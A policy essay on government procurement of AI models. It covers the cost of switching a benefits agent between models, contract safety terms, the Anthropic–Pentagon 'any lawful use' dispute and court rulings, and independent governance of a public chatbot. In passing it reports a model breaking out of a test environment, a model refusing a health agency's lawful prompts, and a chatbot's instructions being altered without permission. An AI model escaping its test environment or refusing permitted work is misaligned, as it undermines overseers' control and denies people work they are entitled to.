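Several developers made offers at once, so an agency could protect itself by running the same work on two models during the cheap period. It would learn how hard it was to switch between them before paying full price for either.

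### What ties a service to one model

Although the benefits office's system instructions are only text, they can be hard to move to another model because staff wrote many of them to correct the habits of the current one. A line telling the agent to be less apologetic may make another model curt with someone who is about to lose her home. If staff record why they added each instruction and which test it helped the agent pass, a later team can safely remove it. They should also keep the examples used for fine-tuning, since they may not be able to take the tuned model to a new supplier.

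The office should be able to reuse its test suite, the set of cases staff use to check the agent, easily with a new model because it owns the questions and knows the right answers. Reuse is harder if the expected answers copy the old model's wording, or if the old model marks the new one's answers, since models tend to give higher marks to writing like their own. Experienced caseworkers can avoid this by specifying the correct outcome, such as "ask for the March payslip", and leaving the wording open.

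The agent's tools, such as its earnings lookup, connect to the model through formats that vary between developers. The CMA reports that Amazon and Microsoft are adopting common standards for connecting agents, which should make switching easier. Models will still behave differently. For example, one might check earnings before writing to a claimant, while another writes first. If the order matters, the office should enforce it in ordinary software. The search system can also make it harder to change supplier. In GOV.UK Chat, Amazon's model turns each passage into numbers that another company's model cannot use. Replacing Claude would not affect those numbers, but replacing Amazon's model would mean converting all 700,000 passages again.

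The cost of changing staff habits is harder to estimate. After a year, caseworkers know that the agent often mistakes overtime for regular pay, and they check for it. A new model may handle overtime well but misread childcare costs, which nobody has learned to check. Training should therefore include examples of the new model's mistakes as well as instructions for using it.

Security approval can take longer than all the engineering work needed to switch suppliers, because officials may have to assess a new developer, its cloud and its handling of personal data. A central body could approve two developers for use by all ministries, so that no ministry has to wait for approval when it switches between them.

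Stored conversations also tie the office to its supplier if only the supplier's software can open them. Claimants may need these records for an appeal long after the contract ends, so the office should keep readable copies in its own database. Some developers return part of a model's reasoning in encrypted form, which a rival's model cannot use. The agent should therefore write a plain summary of each unfinished case so that another model or a person could take over the case.

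### Measuring the cost of leaving

The office can estimate its switching cost by timing how long it takes to move a small part of the service to another model. Lessons from the mainframe conversions may help it avoid an estimate that is far too low.

1. Get approval for the second model to handle real case data, and record how long this takes and what it costs.
2. Choose tasks at random from the past year, then add some of the hardest, such as claims with irregular earnings. Unlike the Department of Energy, do not rely on tidy test examples.
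3. Set a deadline and a pass mark in advance, for instance six weeks and no more serious errors than the present agent makes. The office's own team should do the work without the current supplier's engineers, who may not help in a real dispute.
4. Run the new model with nothing changed and note what fails. Then fix the failures, recording the hours spent on instructions, tools and tests separately.
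5. Give both models the same incoming claims for two weeks, but let only the old model's recommendations reach caseworkers. Where the models disagree, ask a caseworker to judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
6. Move a small share of live claims to the new model, with a person checking every recommendation, and then move them back.
7. Scale up the results and add the costs that a short trial misses, especially staff training and running both services at once.

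Suppose the trial moves five of the agent's hundred kinds of task and costs $150,000. At that rate, moving all of them would cost $3 million. The office adds $1 million for security approval, $3 million for training and $5 million for running both services for ten months, for a total of $12 million. If the move overran by the same proportion as the Veterans Administration's did, running both services would cost nearly $6 million more. Shortening the overlap may therefore save the office more than rewriting its instructions efficiently.

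AI should reduce the engineering cost of changing supplier. The CMA expects coding agents to make switching easier "at least to a degree", and by late 2026 they could do much of the rewriting. But they cannot give security approval or retrain caseworkers' judgement, so the cost of those tasks will probably make up a growing share of the total.

The trial also shows whether the office could move within the time its suppliers allow. Google gives customers 60 days under its free switching programme, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. An office that takes ten months to move would need a different arrangement.

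The office should repeat the trial every year and whenever its developer announces a replacement model, and keep the results where new staff can find them. GAO blamed poor estimates largely on missing records, because an agency might convert its computers only once in eight years and the people who had done it before had often left.

An office may renew a contract because the current model is the best one, so renewal alone does not show that it is locked in. Managers should worry if the cost of switching rises from one trial to the next while the service does the same work, or if a tender asks for features that only the current supplier has and no caseworker can explain why claimants need them. They should also worry if the office accepts a price rise without asking a rival for a quote, or if nobody can export last month's conversations. A team that keeps postponing the trial because the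 service is too busy would probably also struggle to switch suppliers in an emergency.

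## Writing safety terms into the contract

Even a benefits office that could easily leave its supplier has to get safety promises in writing, because a developer owes a customer little beyond what their contract says. Most contract terms affect only the buyer who negotiated them. But if enough buyers, or one very large one, insist on the same term, suppliers may change the product they sell to everyone. The government has then set a rule for the industry through its purchasing terms instead of by law. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls this regulation by contract and describes three routes to it in the United States. Congress can pass a purchasing law, the president can issue an order that officials turn into purchasing rules, or a single agency can write a preference into its own tender.

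### How a purchasing rule spreads

Congress used a purchasing law to make technology more accessible. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which became binding in 1998, requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Although the law does not regulate software companies, those that wanted federal business had to document, for example, whether a blind person could operate their programs with a screen reader. According to Tillipman, other public bodies and large companies then asked for the same documentation, and suppliers saved money by selling one accessible version to everybody.

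Tillipman does not measure how much of this change came from Section 508, and companies had other reasons to act, such as discrimination lawsuits. Agencies themselves have followed the law poorly. In the first government-wide assessment, in 2023, fewer than 30 per cent of their most-viewed web pages, documents and videos fully met the standard.

An AI safety rule would spread in the same way only if making a separate government version cost the developer more than changing the version everyone uses. Developers can easily vary filters and usage policies between customers, so a rule about them will probably affect only the government's version. A rule on testing before release could cover every customer, but only if the contract requires the testing before the developer releases the model to anyone. If it requires three months of testing before the office receives the model, the developer can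 release the model to everyone else at once and supply the office later. Developers will resist a requirement that covers every customer much more strongly.

FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, began in 2011 as executive policy. The White House budget office told agencies how to check the services' security and set up a shared process so that each agency did not have to repeat the work. FedRAMP approval soon became a practical condition of selling cloud services to the government, and Congress wrote the scheme into law in 2022. Tillipman expects something similar for frontier models, because few agencies can test one themselves and an official who buys a model that later causes harm will want to point to a certificate. Suppliers can slow this process, as defence contractors did when they narrowed a Pentagon cybersecurity scheme and delayed it for years.

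An individual agency can start with its own tender. Suppose the benefits office wants an independent laboratory to have tested the model behind its agent for dangerous abilities. It can reject every bid without a test report, or it can award points for one, say 10 out of 100.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on past claims (out of 60) | 50 | 54 |
| Price (out of 30) | 22 | 27 |
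| Independent test report (out of 10) | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 82 | 81 |

Developer A wins by one point, and B learns that a report would have won it the contract. If the office had offered only 5 points, B would have won by 81 to 77 and would have had no reason to change. Making a report a minimum condition would have excluded B however accurate its agent was, and would have left the office with no bids if neither developer had one.

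Tillipman thinks a scoring advantage is often more effective than a requirement at first, because suppliers adapt to it before anyone announces a requirement. Once most suppliers have a report, the office can require one without losing many bidders.

### Six safety terms

Several terms could help an office find out whether a model is safe and make the developer respond if it is not. Each can fail even when the developer follows the term's wording.

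| Term | What it can prove | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Test results before an update | How a particular version performed on particular tests | The developer picks easy tests, or tests a different version from the one it delivers |
| Incident reports | What the developer knew about a failure, and when | Nobody notices the failure, or it falls outside the contract's definition |
| Audit rights | Whether the developer's records and procedures match its promises | Auditors see documents but cannot run the model |
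| Notice of changed safeguards | That the developer disclosed a change before making it | The notice is too vague or too late for the office to test the change |
| Duties on subcontractors | That each company in the chain accepted the duty | The company that signs has no power over the developer |
| Exit help | Whether the office can move its service, if the two sides rehearse the move | The developer hands over the files but switches off the model too soon |

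The General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft clause for federal AI contracts on 6 March 2026 that included versions of several of these terms. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that suppliers would have had to give 30 days' written notice before a material change to a model or its safeguards. That would give the benefits office time to run the new version on old claims, but 30 days is too long to wait for the repair of a known weakness. The office could allow urgent repairs at once, provided the developer tells it the same day and can reverse them if, for example, a hastily written filter blocks harmless messages.

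Under the same draft, suppliers would have had to report confirmed or suspected security incidents within 72 hours, send daily updates and keep the evidence for at least 90 days. Baker Botts, another law firm, objected that the draft did not define a reportable incident. Leaked case files would clearly count, but a model that misread overtime for a month probably would not, even though it might harm more claimants. The benefits office should therefore list the failures it wants reported, including failures outside its own service. Every office that uses a developer's model has reason to know if the model breaks out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026.

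GSA also wanted the right to run its own automated tests at any time, without disclosing its methods, and to suspend a system that did badly. Keeping the methods secret stops a developer from training its model to pass the tests, but it also leaves a supplier unable to challenge a mistaken result. The office could keep its questions secret and let an independent expert review any result that the supplier disputes.

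Duties on subcontractors matter because many agencies buy AI from a company that has licensed the model from someone else. Baker Botts describes a firm of 200 people that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the GSA draft, the firm would have had to vouch for the developer of the model in its tool, even though it had no power to negotiate the developer's standard online terms. A false assurance could be expensive, because the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Employees who report a false claim can share in the money, and whistleblowers filed 1,297 such cases in the 2025 financial year.

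This law could make safety terms much more effective, because an engineer who knew a company had hidden a failed test would have a financial reason to report it. In the Baker Botts example, however, the small firm would be liable even though the developer controlled the model. A central purchasing body could avoid this by signing a separate safety agreement with each developer, covering every agency that uses the developer's model through another company.

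The draft's terms on leaving a supplier included tools for exporting past conversations and documents in open formats. The benefits office in the earlier example would also need the old model to keep running during its ten-month move. The Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems in 2026.

### European and British templates

Few public bodies have the lawyers to draft such terms from scratch, so governments publish templates. In 2023, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission issued model clauses for AI, based on the city of Amsterdam's terms for algorithms. The group revised them in March 2025 to match the AI Act. The full version is for systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that help public authorities decide who receives benefits. It requires suppliers to manage risks throughout the system's life, hand over technical documentation,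 keep logs and make human oversight possible. Suppliers must also help the buyer explain individual decisions, so a cleaner who lost her rent support could find out how the agent had reached its recommendation.

The European clauses leave payment, liability and intellectual property to the main contract. Britain's Model Services Contract, which the government wrote for large outsourced services of all kinds, is strong in those areas. It gives a department wide rights to inspect the supplier's records and requires an exit plan. If the service is failing, the department can "step in" and run it for a time. The government's 2025 procurement guidance on AI adds sample questions that ask bidders how they use AI.

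A benefits office could attach the European clauses to a contract with British-style exit terms and cover most of the six terms in the table. Some of the promises would still be hard to enforce with a licensed model. A reseller cannot document training it did not carry out, and an office that steps in can take over the software around Claude but not Claude itself. Both templates deal with the system the buyer receives, so an office that wanted to influence how a developer tests its models before releasing them to anyone would have to write that term itself.

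### A clause against refusals

The safety terms attracted less attention than another clause in GSA's draft, which would have weakened safeguards. This clause would have required suppliers to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. It would have overridden the developer's usage policy, even if the developer had no contract with the government.

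GSA did not ask suppliers to retrain their models or change the weights. Baker Botts concludes that GSA was targeting system instructions, filters and use restrictions. The distinction is not entirely clear, because many of the refusals a model learns in training also began as company policy.

Agencies have a reason to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A disease agency presumably has to ask about things that a company would rather not discuss with the public. The government argues more broadly that a supplier should not add its own restrictions to the legal limits on what an agency may do.

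But the disease agency's problem had a narrower solution. Anthropic worked with the government to adapt the system to the agency's needs, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. A contract could require this kind of adjustment within a fixed time, with a named official's approval, while keeping the other safeguards in place.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and three other organisations objected that the government often interprets the law loosely, especially on surveillance. EFF's *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026) urged GSA to start again. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the draft also required truthful answers, although developers often make a model refuse because it cannot answer reliably. The firm warned that the best developers might stop selling through GSA, and that a company might be unable to obey both this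 clause and the EU's AI Act. The conflict with EU law may be smaller than the firm suggests, since a developer could turn its filters off for American agencies and leave them on in Europe.

GSA first allowed 14 days for comments, then extended the deadline to 3 April and postponed the clause, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). It published a second draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that this draft covers only large language models that process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reports that the draft also strictly limits the government's licence, which had covered any lawful purpose, and confirms that the contractor still owns the underlying model. The licence and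 the ban on refusals were separate terms in the first draft, so a narrower licence does not by itself restore suppliers' right to refuse, and suppliers would need to check the final wording for both.

### The limits Anthropic would not drop

The Pentagon had already demanded similar terms from Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, and Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for them. By January 2026 they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but Anthropic still banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Despite these bans, the Pentagon had cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of checks, and had signed an agreement with it in July 2025.

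In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's general AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead of Anthropic's own restrictions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this a requirement for all suppliers. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reports that every contract for AI services had to include such language within 180 days.

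Amodei explained Anthropic's objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

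Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

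Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and said he thought they were "very close here".

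### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It sued in both on 9 March.

| | Law of 2010 | Law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary sabotaging or otherwise subverting a national security system | Any person manipulating a product so as to deny its function, as the court read it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
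| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Reason for the designation, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism of the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the first designation, along with the president's ban and Hegseth's wider boycott. On 8 April, the Washington court declined to suspend the second designation. It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Together, the rulings left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but let other agencies keep using Claude, MeriTalk reported. Defence contractors could also use it, except in their work for the Pentagon.

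By the time Lin made a final ruling in August, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already on military systems. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model and that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had not shown that it considered milder measures. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

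The Washington court took a broader view of the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a remote "kill switch" did not reassure the majority, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the military cannot use the old one for ever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion.

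Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she thought it covered deliberate deception, not a contractor that openly insists on its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The majority said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, but the two courts disagreed about the government's motive. The majority's account fits the fact that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years but was designated only after it refused the contract term. The account is harder to reconcile with Michael's email, because a Pentagon that truly feared sabotage would probably not have been close to a new contract with Anthropic the day after designating it.

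On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018, the full court has reversed three major rulings in which a smaller panel sided with the executive. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

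### Who should limit military use

The government's main argument is that elected leaders and their appointees, unlike a supplier, are accountable for military decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Katsas raised the possibility of an over-restricted model shutting down during an operation.

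Michael gave two examples of how this might happen. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to its bans. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the government presented no evidence that the company had tried to stop it. The phone call is the better example, because no commander would want to wait for a company's approval during an attack.

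Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argued that a developer knows how its model fails and should not sell it for work the model cannot do safely. This argument is persuasive for autonomous weapons, where the question is largely technical and the Pentagon could check the answer by testing. It is less persuasive for surveillance, because even a perfectly reliable model could be used to watch millions of people. A country's legislature should decide how much surveillance to permit, and Anthropic has no democratic authority to make that decision.

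But "lawful" is a weak limit if Congress has not yet considered what AI makes possible and the agency interprets the law itself. Tillipman argues that a contract is the wrong place to settle such questions, whichever side writes it, because the public has no part in the negotiation and the terms bind only those who sign. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that it appears settled that government will decide which uses are too dangerous. He also notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law to guide those decisions.

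A contract could still be useful until Congress acts. For example, it could require a human to approve any use of lethal force and record each decision, and an inspector from outside the chain of command to check the records. The developer would have no veto, and a commander would not have to consult it.

### What rival developers did

OpenAI had negotiated its own Pentagon agreement in a few days. It accepted "any lawful use" and tied its limits on surveillance and weapons to existing laws and Pentagon policies. Anthropic had wanted bans that didn't depend on those laws and policies. Under OpenAI's approach, Tillipman explains, the Pentagon decides what the laws and policies mean in practice. A contractor that disagrees can usually seek a remedy only months or years later.

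Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". By 2 March OpenAI had announced a new term stating that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services.

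Staff and customers had won a new safeguard in about three days, though Tillipman doubts how much it protects. The word "intentionally" in the ban might allow surveillance that is a by-product of another task, and the ban applies "consistent with applicable laws", which the government interprets. OpenAI's technical controls may protect people better than the wording, because a filter can stop a forbidden use as it happens. But the agreement promises the government any lawful use, and Tillipman asks which term would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful request. Altman told employees he hoped the government would tolerate the filters because OpenAI's models were good. He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

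Competition gave the Pentagon much of its leverage. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and several of them soon signed. But The Washington Post reported that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

A government that wanted stronger safeguards could use the same methods, including standard terms, a deadline and a rival ready to sign. Bargaining would be harder, because OpenAI could accept "any lawful use" for one customer alone, while longer testing before every release would delay a developer's sales to every customer.

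## Deciding who sets what the service may say

A government that wins the power to change a model's answers still has to decide who in the state may use that power. Suppose a claimant asks the benefits office's AI agent how much rent support she can get. The law determines the answer, so the office only has to get it right. She then asks whether last year's cut in rent support made more people homeless. The minister who made the cut and the opposition would prefer different answers, but the agent should report the evidence regardless of whom it embarrasses.

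If the public controls the service, anyone can find out who set the rules for such answers, complain about the rules and press parliament to change them. But if the government of the day controls it, a minister can phone staff and ask them to add a sentence to the agent's instructions, perhaps telling it to stress the money saved. No claimant would see that sentence, but it could affect thousands of conversations. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other subjects. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and the company began publishing them.

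### How the BBC keeps ministers at a distance

Public broadcasters have faced this problem for about a century, because the politicians who create and fund them also appear in their news. In Britain, a royal charter sets out the BBC's purposes and guarantees its editorial independence. The government renews it about once a decade, and the current one runs from 2017 to the end of 2027. Ministers in effect choose the chair and four other members of the BBC's 14-member board. The board picks the other nine, including the director-general, who makes the final decisions on programmes.

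Households pay for most of the BBC through a licence fee. Ministers set the fee for several years at a time, so they cannot easily cut the budget soon after an awkward interview. Journalists follow a published editorial code that requires impartiality and sets out when to consult a senior editor. A viewer who thinks a programme broke the code can complain to the BBC and then appeal to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

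These safeguards have sometimes failed without a minister giving an order. In 1985 the home secretary, Leon Brittan, wrote to ask the BBC not to show *Real Lives*, a documentary that featured the Irish republican Martin McGuinness. The governors, who then oversaw the BBC, watched the film and withdrew it. Journalists went on strike for a day, and the BBC showed a slightly altered version that autumn. In January 1987 the governors forced out the director-general, Alasdair Milne. Margaret Thatcher's government had appointed their chairman a few months earlier.

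Appointments caused trouble again in 2023, when Richard Sharp resigned as BBC chair after an inquiry found that he had broken the appointments code. He had not disclosed his involvement in Boris Johnson's private finances before Johnson, then prime minister, chose him for the post. Multi-year funding also protects the BBC less than it seems to, because ministers still set the next settlement when each period ends. In January 2022 the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, froze the licence fee for two years while prices were rising fast.

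British governments have also restricted broadcasters openly. From 1988 to 1994, a written order stopped them from airing the voices of people who spoke for Sinn Féin and several other Northern Irish groups. Broadcasters hired actors to read their words, so viewers could hear that a restriction applied and judge it.

### What research on state media has found

*Who Owns the Media?* (Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues, 2003) traced who owned the five largest newspapers and the five largest television stations in each of 97 countries in 1999. On average, the state controlled 29 per cent of the newspapers and 60 per cent of the stations. After allowing for income, school enrolment, autocracy and the state's role in the rest of the economy, a country whose government owned all the leading newspapers scored 0.18 lower for political rights, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one whose government owned none.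 It also tended to have more corruption and less secure property. For television, most of these differences were not statistically significant.

Private newspapers may explain the weaker result for television, because they can expose what a state channel leaves out. Outcomes were worst where the state owned both newspapers and television. Djankov and colleagues warn that they cannot establish causation from their data, since a government that wants to control information may both buy newspapers and restrict people's rights.

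The study is a good reason not to leave citizens with only state sources. But its state-owned category includes both the BBC and Myanmar's largest television station, which the information ministry ran directly, so designers of a public AI service cannot use it to judge whether charters and boards work.

Hanretty (2009), in *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters*, examined that question for 36 broadcasters in democracies. Since nobody could check every editorial decision, Hanretty used the job security of 266 chief executives as a substitute for independence:

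*I* = 1 − (*TOR* + *VUL*) / 2

*TOR* is 1 divided by the average number of years a chief executive lasted. *VUL* is the share of changes of government followed within six months by a new chief executive. If chief executives last five years on average, and one change of government in four is followed by a new chief executive within six months, the score is 1 − (0.2 + 0.25) / 2, or about 0.78. Switzerland's broadcaster scored 0.96 and the BBC 0.89. Hungary's television service, where six of 14 directors had lasted less than a year, scored 0.36.

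Hanretty also scored each broadcaster's legal protection, giving points for long fixed terms, limits on dismissal and a licence fee that rose automatically, but no funding points if parliament voted the money every year. The predicted independence score was about 0.28 higher with the strongest protection in the sample than with the weakest, roughly the gap between Spain's broadcaster and Austria's. Broadcasters were also more independent in countries that had large newspaper markets in 1975, which Hanretty took as a sign of professional journalism. With an adjustment for formerly communist countries, legal protection and newspaper market size explained just over half of the variation in independence.

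The measure misses some political pressure. The BBC's governors removed Milne more than three years after the previous election, so his departure does not count towards *VUL*. The measure also misses chief executives who keep the job for years by pleasing ministers. A new government can also weaken the legal protection. Spain's 2006 law required two-thirds of parliament to agree on the board of the national broadcaster, RTVE. In 2012 a new government changed the law by decree so that an absolute majority was enough, and RTVE soon had a new president.

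In the six countries that Hanretty studied closely, governments acting alone appointed the least partisan boards. This was unexpected, because in theory a board should be more neutral if more parties have to agree on its members. Parties that share the decision may find it easier to divide the seats than to agree on neutral people. Six countries are too few to settle the matter, and countries where ministers make the appointments may simply have more restrained ministers. Dividing the seats can at least stop any one party from controlling the board.

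### Effects on commercial rivals

A public service may also change what private companies offer, either by raising the standard people expect or by drawing away the companies' customers. In 1999 the consultancy McKinsey compared 20 public broadcasters and argued that popular and distinctive ones pushed commercial channels to make better programmes. But the BBC paid for the study, and countries with good public television may have had more demanding audiences to begin with.

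Academic researchers have found little sign that public broadcasters crowd out commercial news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Does public service media crowd out private news publishers?*, a 2017 study of surveys from six countries found that people who used public broadcasters' news were not significantly less likely to pay for other news online. *Crowding Out* (2020), by Annika Sehl and two colleagues, compared 28 countries and found no significant negative link between the online reach of public and commercial news. The EBU's *New Study* (2025) reports a similar result from the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum, but the EBU is the public broadcasters' association.

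Commercial publishers disagree. News Media Europe (2026), which represents them, complains that public broadcasters have expanded into what are in effect state-funded newspapers. A comparison of 28 countries could easily miss a modest effect, or serious harm in one country.

A public chatbot built on a licensed model would probably put less pressure on its commercial rivals than a public broadcaster does. The BBC makes programmes that compete with those of private channels, whereas the government pays Anthropic, one of GOV.UK Chat's rivals, for the chatbot's answers.

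### How governments now direct what models say

China's 2023 rules require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The United States has no such law, but its government sets political terms for the AI it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires the language models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

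In December the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies how to write this into contracts. They must ask every supplier of a language model for its usage policy, user guides, a way to report biased answers, and a summary of the model's training, risks or test results. For a sensitive use, such as a public chatbot, an agency can also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and anything the developer changed to satisfy a foreign government's rules. It can also request results from tests that compare the model's answers to the same question asked about two political sides. The memo advises agencies not to demand the model's weights, and it lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

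The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned the memo into a contract clause in May. Tillipman cites it as an example of regulation by contract. If officials find systematic bias, the supplier must correct it at its own expense, adjusting the model if necessary. If the supplier fails to do so, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the service or end the contract. For now, the clause does not apply to the contracts under which companies and universities run the department's national laboratories.

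The wording became more even-handed at each stage. Trump's order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. The budget office restated the principle without the example, and the Energy Department's clause forbids default answers that systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint. Few people would object to that aim, but officials who answer to the president decide whether a supplier has met it, and the clause gives no role to anyone independent of them. If an agent told a claimant that researchers had linked the cut in rent support to homelessness, officials might disagree about whether the answer was truthful or biased.

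Parts of the clause would also be useful for safety. Suppliers must give advance notice of significant changes to their safety policies and, if the department asks, describe how they attacked the model to find weaknesses before deployment. An agency could keep these terms and replace the bias tests with safety tests. But a supplier can comply for one customer alone, so the clause, like other rules of this kind, may mainly affect the service that customer receives.

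Other governments want a national version of a commercial chatbot. A person who worked on the Emirati version of ChatGPT told Albergotti that the Emirates hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. The global version would remain available there, with a notice when local law blocks an answer. In a less contentious pilot, OpenAI is adapting ChatGPT to Estonian students' curriculum.

OpenAI says that a local version of ChatGPT may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law forces it to leave something out, ChatGPT will tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. These limits are valuable, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for how its models should behave, applies them only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. The document encourages but does not require organisations with ChatGPT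 subscriptions, and customers that build services on OpenAI's models, to follow them.

A government-hosted service normally belongs to this second group. Its instructions rank below OpenAI's rules but above the user's, so a citizen could not cancel an instruction to defend the minister. OpenAI's red lines still apply, including bans on manipulation and on eroding participation in civic life, but a slightly slanted summary of research on homelessness might not cross them.

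### Where the comparison with broadcasting fails

A BBC editor commissions a programme, watches it and can cut a line before the public sees it. Staff at the benefits office can't check each answer first, because the model writes it while the claimant waits. The office can only add instructions and filters to a model whose behaviour the developer trained. If the model's training material on housing policy was mainly American, its answers may be balanced by the standards of American politics, and an instruction to be balanced may not correct this.

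Everyone who watches a programme sees the same thing, but a chatbot answers each person privately. A claimant who gets a slanted answer may never learn that her neighbour got a fairer one, and the model may answer differently when a complaints officer repeats the question. The officer therefore needs the original log, and should ask the question many times in different words. A professional tradition also seems to have protected broadcasters, but people who write system instructions have no long-established code of their own.

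Outsiders can in one respect examine a chatbot more easily than a newsroom, because a few pages of instructions contain much of its editorial policy. The office can publish these instructions with the date, author and reason for every change. It may need to withhold a few lines that would help an attacker, but an independent reviewer can read those in private.

### Dividing the powers

The division below would let ministers run public policy without letting them dictate how the agent describes its results.

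| | Decides | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers, with parliament's approval | The service's purpose, its budget for five years or more, and the law and guidance it explains | Give private instructions about answers, or dismiss board members over them |
| Independent board | The editorial code, instructions on contested subjects, tests for bias, and complaints | Change official guidance, or remove safeguards against serious harm |
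| Developer | The model's training, and safeguards against serious harm such as help with weapons | Make changes that affect political answers without notice, or accept secret requests from ministers |

An outside panel could shortlist candidates for each seat on the board, and ministers could choose among them. If the board had nine members on single nine-year terms, with one seat falling vacant each year, a government would need five years to appoint a majority. Only misconduct should be grounds for dismissal. Because Spain's government weakened its own rules so quickly, parliament should put these rules in a law that needs more than a simple majority to change, if the constitution allows it.

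Ministers should be able to correct official facts immediately, for instance if the agent gives people the wrong address for emergency housing. They should give any other direction in writing, and the office should publish it the same day. The agent should tell users when such a direction affects an answer, much as viewers could tell from the actors' voices that the broadcasting ban applied.

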